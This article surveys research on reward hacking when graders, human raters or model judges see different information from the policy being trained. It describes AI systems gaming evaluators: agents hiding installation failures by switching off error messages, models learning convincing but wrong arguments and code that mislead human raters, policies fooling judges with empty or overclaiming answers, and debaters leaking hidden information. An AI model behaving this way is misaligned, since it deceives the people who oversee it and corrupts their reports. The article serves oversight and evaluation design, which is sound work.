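Five short captions leave out most of what is in a photograph. Suppose a grader gives +1 for each detail that the captions confirm and −1 for any other. If a detail is true with probability q, and captions mention true details of that kind with probability m, then including it earns on average

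qm − (1 − qm) = 2qm − 1

A policy that can read a number plate perfectly has q = 1, but it still scores higher on average by leaving the plate out if captions mention number plates less than half of the time. A grader that checked the image would give an expected reward of 2q − 1 for including a detail, so the policy should include anything it is more than 50% sure of. Grading against captions teaches the policy to predict what annotators write down, which usually leads to short, safe descriptions.

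Sun and colleagues' reward model was less crude than this. It also had the image, and it learned from raters who preferred accurate responses whether or not a caption supported them. It could have learned that details missing from the caption are often true, but Sun and colleagues don't test whether it did. For MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 had no image to check, but it was told that the human answer might be incomplete.

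*CCCaption* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) argues that human captions are often incomplete or even wrong, and replaces them with two measures. Correctness is the share of a description's claims that are true of the image. Completeness is the share of the image's facts that the description covers. Suppose an image has ten important facts. A description with eight claims, six of them true, has a correctness of 75% and a completeness of 60%. A description with only two claims, both true, has a correctness of 100% and a completeness of 20%, so it would get the higher reward if only correctness counted.

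Completeness is approximated by having a judge answer questions about the image from the description alone, and correctness by having a judge check each claim against the image. On images with a lot of text, rewarding only correctness raised a small model's correctness from 82.3 to 83.6 but cut its completeness from 50.2 to 40.5. Rewarding both raised correctness to 83.1 and completeness to 55.3. But on charts, rewarding either one alone improved both, so the two don't always conflict.

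How much coverage a model loses also depends on the method. On the AMBER benchmark, Zhang, Bai and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 invented things in 36.4% of its responses and covered 51.0% of the objects in the images. The fine-tuning method with the fewest inventions cut them to 13.4% of responses, with coverage of 47.3%. Another cut them to 16.0% and kept almost all of the coverage, at 50.2%. These models therefore did more than leave things out. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that change how a model writes its response without retraining it. Those that reduced inventions often made the responses less informative.

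### Checking disputed claims against the image

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses a reference caption without treating it as the truth. A judge model receives the image, the policy's caption and the reference caption. It lists the differences between the two captions and checks each one against the image. It may find that either caption is right, or both, or neither. It then records any errors in either caption and how serious they are. A false claim is a major error (weight 1.6), a missing detail is a medium one (1.25), and a fault of style is a minor one (1).

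The researchers turned these records into two rewards. With D differences, and E as the total weight of one caption's errors, they are

relative reward = ½ − ½ × (E of policy − E of reference) / (1.6 × D)

policy-only reward = 1 − (E of policy) / (1.6 × D)

Suppose the judge finds three differences between the policy's description and the reference. The policy's description includes a handbag that isn't in the image, leaves out a shop sign, and words one detail differently but correctly. Its two errors weigh 1.6 + 1.25 = 2.85, and the reference has no errors. The relative reward is 0.20 and the policy-only reward is 0.41. Now suppose the policy's description also mentions a number plate that the reference left out. The judge confirms the plate from the image and records an omission by the reference. The relative reward rises to 0.38 and the policy-only reward to 0.55, so the policy earns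 reward for a true detail missing from the reference.

A very short caption might give the judge nothing to dispute, so when the judge found no differences, the researchers assigned a neutral reward rather than a full one.

The training used a 32-billion-parameter model and 10,000 images. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference captions and also served as the judge. Human captions were used only in the final test, on 160 images. For comparison, the same judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10, with or without the reference.

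The single scores quickly reduced invented details, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts, especially when the judge had no reference. The policy-only reward steadily reduced invented details without a large increase in omissions, while the relative reward kept omissions low. The average score on a public captioning test was 69.5 before this stage of training. It rose to 71.5 with the relative reward, stayed about the same at 69.3 with the policy-only reward, and fell with the single scores, to 67.9 with the reference and 65.8 without it. Giving the judge the reference helped, but changing how it scored the captions helped more.

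The developer still has to decide how much an omission matters. When all errors had equal weight in the relative reward, captions averaged 2.18 invented facts and 0.49 missing ones. With the weights above, they averaged 1.60 invented and 0.76 missing. With heavier penalties for serious errors, they averaged 1.32 invented and 0.92 missing.

The reference also helped the judge find errors. For the same captions from one trained model, Gemini found 1.52 invented details and 0.80 omissions per image when it had the human caption, and 0.97 and 0.44 when it had only the image. Some of the extra errors may be false alarms, since human experts agreed with 87% of the roughly 300 verdicts they checked. The two conditions also used different instructions. Even so, this is fair evidence that a strong judge overlooks things in an image until another description mentions them. A reference caption can be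 useful even when it is incomplete, although the judge may still miss whatever both captions leave out.

A policy can avoid errors by writing "red or brown" or "possibly a dog", so the judge counts such phrases as errors if the image is clear and may accept them if it isn't. This rule follows the distinction between evasive and honest hedging. A second, cruder penalty counts phrases such as "possibly", "about" and "hard to tell". Each caption gets one free hedge per 90 words, and every further hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.9, so a 180-word caption with five hedges keeps 74% of its reward. Hedging phrases made up 1.75% of the words without this penalty and 0.89% with it. The penalty ignores whether the image is clear, so it also discourages honest doubt about a blurred photograph.

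### Captions that another model has to use

*Ground What You See* (Pan, Gan et al., 2026) scores captions without a reference caption. The policy answers questions about images and videos, and must write a caption before reasoning. A separate language model then gets the question and the caption but not the image. If this model answers correctly, the policy earns a caption reward. The evaluator's privileged information is the answer to the question, which is used to test the caption.

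Scoring only the final answer can miss details that a model invents. Ordinary training with GRPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on visual maths from 63.7% to 69.3%, but lowered its score on VideoHallucer, a test of invented details in videos, from 46.5% to 42.3%. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found severe reward hacking when only the outcome earned reward. Larger models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

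The caption reward helped on all three tests in the comparison. The other parts of the method, such as a filter that selects the most useful training questions, appear to have been used throughout.

| Version | Expert video questions | VideoHallucer | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caption | 62.6 | 47.6 | 85.2 |
| Caption without its own reward | 63.3 | 48.6 | 86.6 |
| Caption with its own reward | 65.6 | 50.8 | 88.7 |

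The reward adds about two points on each test, on top of the smaller gain from writing a caption at all. These scores measure the final answers, so they don't show whether the captions themselves became more accurate or complete. A caption can earn the reward just by containing the answer, and false details that don't affect the question don't lower the reward. Tang and colleagues describe this weakness in CapRL, an earlier method that also rewards captions for the questions they help to answer. The CapRL model scored 66.9 for correctness, slightly below the 67.8 of the model it started from. In their own plot of this kind of training, correctness fell in the later stages while the reward kept rising.

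## Human raters who see less than the model

Every evaluator described so far has had information that the policy lacked. When people rate a model's work, the model often has more information than they do. An agent working on someone's computer has a record of every command and error message, while the person rating it may read only a short log. A rater may have three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long story is right, when the model has the story in its prompt.

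### Paying for facts and paying for beliefs

An informed grader has access to the facts z and scores a response a with the reward r(a, z), so the policy can increase its reward only with a response that fits the facts better. This can still teach the policy to guess, but a wrong answer never gets a higher reward for being well argued.

A rater who can't see z has to pay for beliefs instead:

sum over all z of: (probability the rater gives to z after reading a) × r(a, z)

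The rater now both assesses the policy's output a and uses it as part of the evidence for inferring z. The policy can therefore get a higher reward either by doing better or by changing what the rater believes.

Suppose we reverse the coin game, so that the policy sees the coin and the rater sees two closed boxes. The rater knows that the coin is on the left 70% of the time, and sets the reward equal to their estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. If nothing the policy writes changes that estimate, "left" gets a reward of 0.7 and "right" gets 0.3, wherever the coin is. The policy therefore learns to answer "left" every time, and is correct in 70% of rounds although it could be correct in all of them.

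Suppose the policy can add "I can see it shining in there", and this raises the rater's estimate for the named box to 90%. The sentence scores 0.9 whether it is true or false, so training makes it more common but not more truthful. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because training reinforces whatever wording came before high ratings.

### Hidden failures and unneeded proof

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how this affects RLHF. In its model, the rater sees only part of each run, such as a log file. The rater estimates how likely each possible run is given the log, then averages the values of those runs, weighted by likelihood. When comparing two logs, the rater is more likely to prefer the one with the higher average, with the probability given by the same formula that Sun and colleagues used for image descriptions.

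The developer trains a reward model on these comparisons as if the rater had seen everything. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns each run's apparent value, which is how good the run looks to someone who reads its log. The policy then learns to maximize apparent value instead of true value.

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its true value exceeds its apparent value, or zero if it doesn't. Averaged over all of a policy's runs,

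apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the one with the highest true value. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error and apparent value are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its underestimation error and true value are both lower. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

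They prove that if the policy with the highest apparent value is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't have the highest apparent value, then the first policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The result follows almost directly from the equation above. The first policy has a higher apparent value than the truly optimal policy but a lower true value, so its overestimation error must be higher, its underestimation error must be lower, or both. Either difference is enough to establish the corresponding fault, because the other half of each definition already holds.

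One of their examples is an agent that installs two programs, the second of which may fail to install. The agent earns 1 point for installing the first and another 10 for installing the second. It loses 5 points if it tries to install the second and fails, and 1 more if it hides the failure, because the user would want to know. The agent can hide a failure by switching off error messages, which leaves no entry for the second program in the log, just as if the agent had never tried to install it. When there is no entry, the rater has to decide how likely it is that the agent hid a failure. The table gives average values for two versions of the example.

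| Agent's policy | True value (50% chance of success) | Apparent value (rater 50% suspicious) | True value (10% chance of success) | Apparent value (rater 90% suspicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the first program | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try the second openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try the second and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first version, the rater scores a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4 points. A silent log could mean that the agent hid a failure (−5) or never tried (1), so a rater who thinks these are equally likely scores it at −2. Hiding a failure therefore makes a run look 2 points better when it is really 1 point worse, and the agent learns to hide errors. Its overestimation error is 1.5, compared with 0 for the policy that leaves errors visible, so this is deceptive inflation.

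Hiding stops being worthwhile once the rater's suspicion is above five in six, but suspicion causes a different problem. In the second version, the agent should stop after the first program, because the second will probably fail. But stopping leaves nothing in the log about the second program, and a suspicious rater takes that for a hidden failure. The agent therefore learns to attempt the installation openly. This is an example of overjustification, in which the agent gives up 3.5 points on average to show the rater that it isn't hiding a failure.

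Too much trust from the rater also causes problems. In another example, the log shows nothing about the second installation when it succeeds. If the rater is 90% sure that no output means success, the agent learns not to attempt the installation, since it gets most of the credit anyway. If the rater is only 10% sure, the agent learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues trained policies on these examples with simulated raters, and the policies switched behaviour at almost exactly the levels of trust and suspicion that the theory predicts.

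The rater's beliefs cause these problems partly because they stay the same while the policy changes. Once the agent in the first version always hides errors, every silent log means a hidden failure. A rater who realised this would value silence at −5 and the hiding policy at 3.0, less than the open policy. Lang and colleagues show that a perfect reasoner who knew a policy would judge it correctly on average. Real raters don't know the policy or calculate averages over every possible course of events. Lang and colleagues regard their assumptions as optimistic and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

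### Raters with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now several generations old. One answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs to solve algorithmic problems.

For the stories, the researchers trained the policy with one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers to such questions, and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This imitated human raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

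Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students rated 250 outputs from each model without knowing whether each came from before or after training. The readers had the story and three minutes per answer, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Training changed the ratings but barely changed the share of correct outputs.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Rater errors | Wrong outputs approved |
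|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Less effort by the raters can't explain the change, because readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

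Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but the trained version invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first, so raters had to rely on their own tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

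Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for actual correctness, which allows a fairly direct comparison with rewarding what raters believe is correct. Correctness went up, approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters approved far fewer wrong outputs than after the original training. On the stories, the arguments became unconvincing because they no longer affected the reward, and raters often said they were unsure.

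### A disputed result

In their 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that neither reward model had received the story. The policy received only the story's opening, because the program cut the policy's input to a few hundred tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The policy therefore usually couldn't work out the answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it either. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time, with an argument for it.

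They then repeated the training with general preferences, but gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but withheld the full story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They also point out that many developers have to shorten inputs because they lack computing power.

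The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but it is consistent with the theory. The critique let the evaluator see what makes an answer correct, and the policy learned to answer correctly. The policy learned almost nothing about the stories when the evaluator lacked that information. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on their users' ratings.

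The programming result has held up better. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect, but they didn't repeat that training or any of the human ratings.

Later work suggests that explanations can mislead people even when they weren't trained to win human approval. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether a model's answers were correct and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. They accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards, and some of the extra answers they accepted were wrong.

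### One adviser or two debaters

If a rater's beliefs depend on what the model writes, one remedy is to have someone with the same information as the model argue back. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the same collection of stories that Wen and colleagues later used. Judges who never saw the story chose between two answers with help from people who had read it.

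In a debate, two experts argued for opposite answers. In consultancy, the alternative, a single expert argued for an answer that was correct half of the time. Experts in both could support their claims with short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. They were scored with a proper scoring rule, the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round.

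| Experts | Judges correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 84% | −0.89 |
| One human adviser | 74% | −1.24 |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 78% | −1.20 |
| One GPT-4 adviser | 80% | −1.16 |

Only the human debates scored higher than −1, the score a judge would have received for answering "50%" and stopping immediately. Debates were also shorter than consultancies and revealed 3.5% of the story on average.

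Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. If the judge's verdict were the reward, a dishonest policy would be rewarded quite often. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. When judges got debates wrong, the most common cause was that the honest debater had missed useful evidence (46%). In a quarter of those debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

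GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were correct 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. It also repeated quotations and seldom responded to its opponent's points. These weaknesses probably explain why debate didn't help with GPT-4, and they suggest that a single adviser becomes more dangerous as it gets better at arguing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a later experiment with model debaters, found that human judges were more accurate and better calibrated with debate than with consultancy.

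Debate works as a source of reward only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one. That is plausible for stories, where one quotation can settle the question. Michael and colleagues warn that it may not hold when the evidence is too complicated for judges to follow or when they already have strong views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19, and its human judges were correct 70.1% of the time. The debaters in the story experiment hadn't been trained to win, so the experiment shows how often judges would have rewarded the truth, but not what a model would learn from their verdicts.

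A judge can reach the correct verdict and still come away with false beliefs about other things. A debater can often win with any of several true arguments. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) prove, for a mathematical model of debate, that a debater can choose among these arguments in a way that passes the judge information about an unrelated matter. Each round may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

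### Working out what the rater believed

A developer can also leave what the rater sees unchanged and account for the rater's beliefs when interpreting the ratings. In a simulation from 2017, a robot hand hovered between the camera and a ball, and people who watched the video thought it was holding the ball. Suppose a rater values a real grasp at 1, is 90% sure of having seen one, and so rates the video 0.9. Ordinary training would reward hovering with 0.9. A developer who knows what the rater believed can work out that a grasp is worth 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 and that hovering, which involves no grasp, is worth 0.

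Lang and colleagues tried this with four versions of their installation examples, assuming the developer knew the rater's beliefs exactly. Ordinary training failed in all four. The corrected method found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

In the fourth, the agent still hid errors, because the ratings didn't contain enough information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent has switched off error messages, so ratings reveal only an average of the two cases. If the rater thinks both cases are equally likely, a total value of 11 for each fits every comparison, but so does 21 with the messages off and 1 with them on. More ratings can't show which pair is right, and a policy trained on the second pair would switch the messages off.

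The method also needs a description of what raters believe, and nobody can write one that covers every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose describing beliefs by features instead, such as "the ball was grasped". They assume that a run's value is a weighted sum of its features. The developer can then recover the values if the rater's beliefs vary enough across observations to separate the features. The developer doesn't need the rater's exact list of features, as long as a linear map converts the developer's list into the rater's. Lang and Forré suggest that a large model's internal representations might supply such a list, but they haven't tested this.

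Raters' beliefs can also change while they work. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which telling people different things about an agent's abilities changed which of its actions they preferred. A rater who expects the agent to complete a risky route perfectly may prefer that route, even if the trained agent will often fail on it. A developer who models raters' beliefs would have to update that model as the beliefs change, but could also try to correct the beliefs by telling raters what the agent can do.

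### Giving the evaluator more to see

The more obvious solution is to show raters what was hidden. If they see everything that matters and choose as the theory assumes, their comparisons determine the value of every run, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. But raters may not take in everything they are shown: the readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had the whole story and still made many mistakes in the three minutes they were given.

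Sometimes the missing facts are about the future. Advice can sound good and turn out badly, and a rater who judges it straight away has to predict the result. *RLHS* (2025) simulates the consequences of the advice before collecting feedback. The method depends on the simulated consequences being close to the real ones.

When the record of a run is too long for people to read, another model can read it. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a monitor alongside the agent. The monitor reads the full record of each run and either describes a deception or reports that there was none. A verifier checks the monitor's claim against the record. Training rewards the monitor for correct accusations and penalizes it for false accusations and missed deceptions. It also penalizes the agent for each deception the verifier confirms.

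The penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains from misleading the rater. In the first version of the installation example, hiding errors looks 1 point better on average, and half of the runs end in a hidden failure. A monitor that caught every hidden failure would have to deduct more than 2 points for each one.

Li and colleagues prove that with such a penalty and a perfect verifier, the agent does best by not deceiving anyone. The result assumes that the record is complete, and it still holds if the verifier makes errors, as long as they are too small to make a bad accusation score better than a good one. In tests with small models, their method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative, and it still helped when the monitor was clearly weaker than the agent.

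### Checks that a person can carry out

People may do better with several small checks than with one large judgement. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a procedure in which a person challenges parts of a model's argument, accepts the claim after enough successful checks, and rejects it after any failure. The procedure's reliability depends on how likely each check is to expose a false claim, however cleverly the model answers.

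Suppose each check exposes a false claim at least half of the time. If the person makes no mistakes, a false claim survives five checks at most once in 32 times. But if the person wrongly fails a sound step 2% of the time, a true claim survives five checks only 90% of the time, and more checks would lower that further. Splitting a review into small checks therefore helps only if each check becomes easy enough to make up for the extra chances of a mistake.

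Some tasks allow checks of this kind. For example, to test a claim that a conference timetable has no clashes, an organiser can pick requirements at random and compare them with the records. But if the timetable breaks one of 20 requirements, a single random check finds the problem only 5% of the time, so the organiser might as well check all 20. For most essays, plans and advice, nobody knows how likely a given question is to expose a false claim, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

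Experiments with human raters have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues tested their own procedure only with models in both roles, but they review several human experiments. In a 2020 experiment, judges who each saw a single step of an argument caught some faults, but their combined verdict was unreliable. In a 2022 experiment, written criticism from a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could verify, and people with little time also found those solutions easier to check. With this method, the policy learns to work within the rater's limits.

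## Model judges with and without the reference answer

A well-argued mistake can persuade a model judge much as it can persuade a human rater. But the developer controls exactly what a model judge sees, and can run the same judge on the same response with and without the reference answer. This separates the effect of the judge's information from the effect of its ability.

### What a judge gains from seeing more

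*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in any of three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge without the passages would reward the reply because it looks like honest hedging.

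Kumar and colleagues also tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on claims that a source either supported or didn't. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance.

References can help with open-ended writing too. *RAVEL* (2026) measured how often a judge agreed with people about which of two texts was better. On one writing task, agreement fell from 92% with the reference to 56% without it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 open models as judges and found that references helped the weaker ones most. With references, the judges also agreed with each other more often, 81.4% of the time compared with 76.6%.

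However, a reference can mislead a judge when many answers would be acceptable. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct summary of a news article instead of the article itself, it judged other summaries no more accurately than when it had neither (0.552 against 0.565). Giving the judge the article increased its precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to real errors, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A likely reason is that the judge treated true details as errors when the reference left them out.

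Feedback from a judge that sees too little can be worse than no feedback. In another of their experiments, a model revised its responses to meet a list of requirements. It met 84% of them at first, 87% after being told only to revise, and 70% after feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the task. Few real judges see that little, but feedback from a judge that saw the user's request without the requirements lowered the share nearly as much.

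### A model that trains on its own verdicts

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* tests what a model learns from a judge that doesn't have the reference answer. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered each school maths problem four times, then judged its own answers. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The model had to answer in a fixed format with its thinking mode off, which kept its accuracy low. A separate program compared its final answers with a hidden answer key, but the results never reached the judge or affected training.

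After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the model's answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%. True accuracy was 20.9% before training and 20.2% afterwards.

The paper's explanation is that a judge looking at a finished answer assesses how plausible it is, not whether it is correct. The share of answers it accepts is

accuracy × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

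The judge already accepted about 96% of correct answers, so the model could gain approval only by answering more questions correctly or by getting the judge to accept more of its wrong answers. In the run with the smallest effect, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. These accepted wrong answers had become shorter on average, with tidy working and faulty arithmetic.

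The judge can overrate the model by at most the model's share of wrong answers, so a more accurate model has less to gain from persuasion. When the models could write out their reasoning, they started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap between judged and true accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 points. The 74-point gap therefore comes from a setup that deliberately made the model fail often. Hard tasks can also make a model fail often, even when it can reason freely. In one such case, a smaller model solved 30% of recent programming problems, and when it judged its own answers, it overrated its accuracy by 28 points before any training.

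When training reinforced the answers that matched the hidden key, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge became no more lenient. This control shows that the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from the training method. The accuracy gain was small, so using the key did more to keep the model from learning to persuade the judge than to improve its arithmetic.

Adding more judges and requiring a majority or even a unanimous vote didn't help much, because the judges all lacked the same information and responded to the same signs of plausibility. A panel of three models from different companies, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the same run. Training directly against such a panel raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73% and made a larger judge outside the panel easier to fool.

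The effect doesn't appear every time. In three of five runs with a Gemma model as both policy and judge, judged accuracy rose without a matching rise in true accuracy.

### Judges that answer first

The judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. When it was only told to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful, it still accepted 72%.

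The judge could solve 93% of these problems itself, but it usually didn't work out the reference answer when it already had a plausible one to look at. A judge that solves each problem without seeing the model's answer accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, which limits false acceptances to its own error rate of about 7%. When such a judge supplied the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The model's accuracy hardly changed, because stopping it from persuading the judge didn't teach it to calculate.

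Answering first works only if the judge can solve the task. In a test where a judge picked the best of 16 programs, it reduced an eight-billion-parameter judge's overrating from 38 to 23 points. It increased the overrating by a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, from 59 to 64 points. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found that a judge that uses its own answer as a reference does better on questions it answered correctly and worse on the others. Answering first also can't supply facts the judge doesn't have, such as the contents of the three passages in the house example.

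### Judges that have the answer but don't use it

A judge may also ignore the reference answer it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 models questions with reference answers and asked them to mark responses by the reference alone. They then replaced the references with incorrect answers. When the replacements were random answers of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges often rejected responses that matched the replacement reference. GPT-5 lost less than three percentage points on every dataset, so newer models may be much better at following the reference.

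The judges seem to have relied on their own knowledge. When the replacement reference matched the judge's own answer, the judge did about as well as with the original. Overruling the reference can be useful if the reference is wrong. But a developer who supplies a reference because the judge's knowledge is unreliable can't assume that the judge will follow it.

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues noticed this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had the question, the reference answer and the policy's response. The policy had learned to write responses of fewer than 30 tokens that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept marking them correct.

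They then gave 12 judges ten such empty responses on five sets of questions. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 67% of them and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model accepted 81%, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, 12% for Claude 4 and 6% for o1. A policy that finds a response like this can earn reward without solving the problem or even making a sensible guess.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on school maths from 88% to zero. This suggests the question had distracted the judge from comparing the two answers. But removing it helped much less on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to interpret the response. Asking the judge to reason first gave worse results in some tests, including for Qwen2.5-72B on school maths.

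A more dependable fix was to retrain the judge. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 responses to a set of 160,000 marked ones. Each added response contained only the opening sentence of a solution and was marked wrong. The retrained seven-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses and still agreed closely with human markers. However, they tested it on a fixed list, while a policy in training can keep trying new responses until the judge wrongly accepts one.

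In a case from April 2026, the model's responses did contain answers, but most were wrong. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HotpotQA questions. The grader was GPT-4o, which had the reference answer and long instructions with worked examples. After about 400 steps, the model's accuracy on SimpleQA, which it hadn't trained on, rose from about 5% to about 95%, as judged by GPT-4o.

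The model had not learned the facts. On a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% of all responses contained the reference answer, down from 8.0% before training. About 85% of the responses that GPT-4o marked correct lacked the reference answer. The post's opening summary gives 6.7% as a share of the responses marked correct, but its table shows that it is a share of all responses. Su doesn't explain why this sample gave 31.3% when the training curve had reached about 95%.

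The model had switched to long, heavily structured responses, often with made-up background information. This is overclaiming, and the grader rewarded it despite having the information to reject it. To test the effect of layout, Su told GPT-4o to restructure other models' responses without changing their answers. Their judged accuracy mostly rose by 7 to 13 points. This suggests that layout affected the grader, but Su doesn't report whether the answers stayed the same, and GPT-4o could have corrected some of them.

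Only one of the 16 runs went wrong. Su then replaced the judge's instructions with a five-line prompt to check whether the response and the reference meant the same thing, and hasn't seen the problem since. A shorter prompt is worth trying, but the failure was so rare that not seeing it again is weak evidence that the new prompt helped.

### Rubrics that reward including things

A rubric gives a judge only part of the answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with rubrics. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, applied the rubric in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, applied it in others. A panel of three leading models checked the results but had no influence on training.

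With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. To see what the model was learning, the researchers looked at criteria the judge had just begun to credit. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% later. With the stronger judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, or a claim the response never stated.

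The rubric's flaws remained even with a stronger judge. After medical training with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

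About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for containing something, and under 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Suppose a model can add a sentence that has a 20% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5 points and is otherwise false. If no criterion penalizes the false version, adding the sentence earns 1 point on average, so a model maximizing its score would add it and then add more like it. A caption grader that deducts points for every unconfirmed detail discourages such guesses.

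The trained model's responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. The panel also consists of models, which may share the judges' weaknesses. Its lower ratings without the rubric may partly reflect a bias against long answers.

### Keeping the answers for an audit

The hidden key in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* and Su's search for the reference answer both show why developers may want to keep some known answers out of training. The judge's scores looked excellent in both cases, and only a simple comparison with the key revealed the problem.

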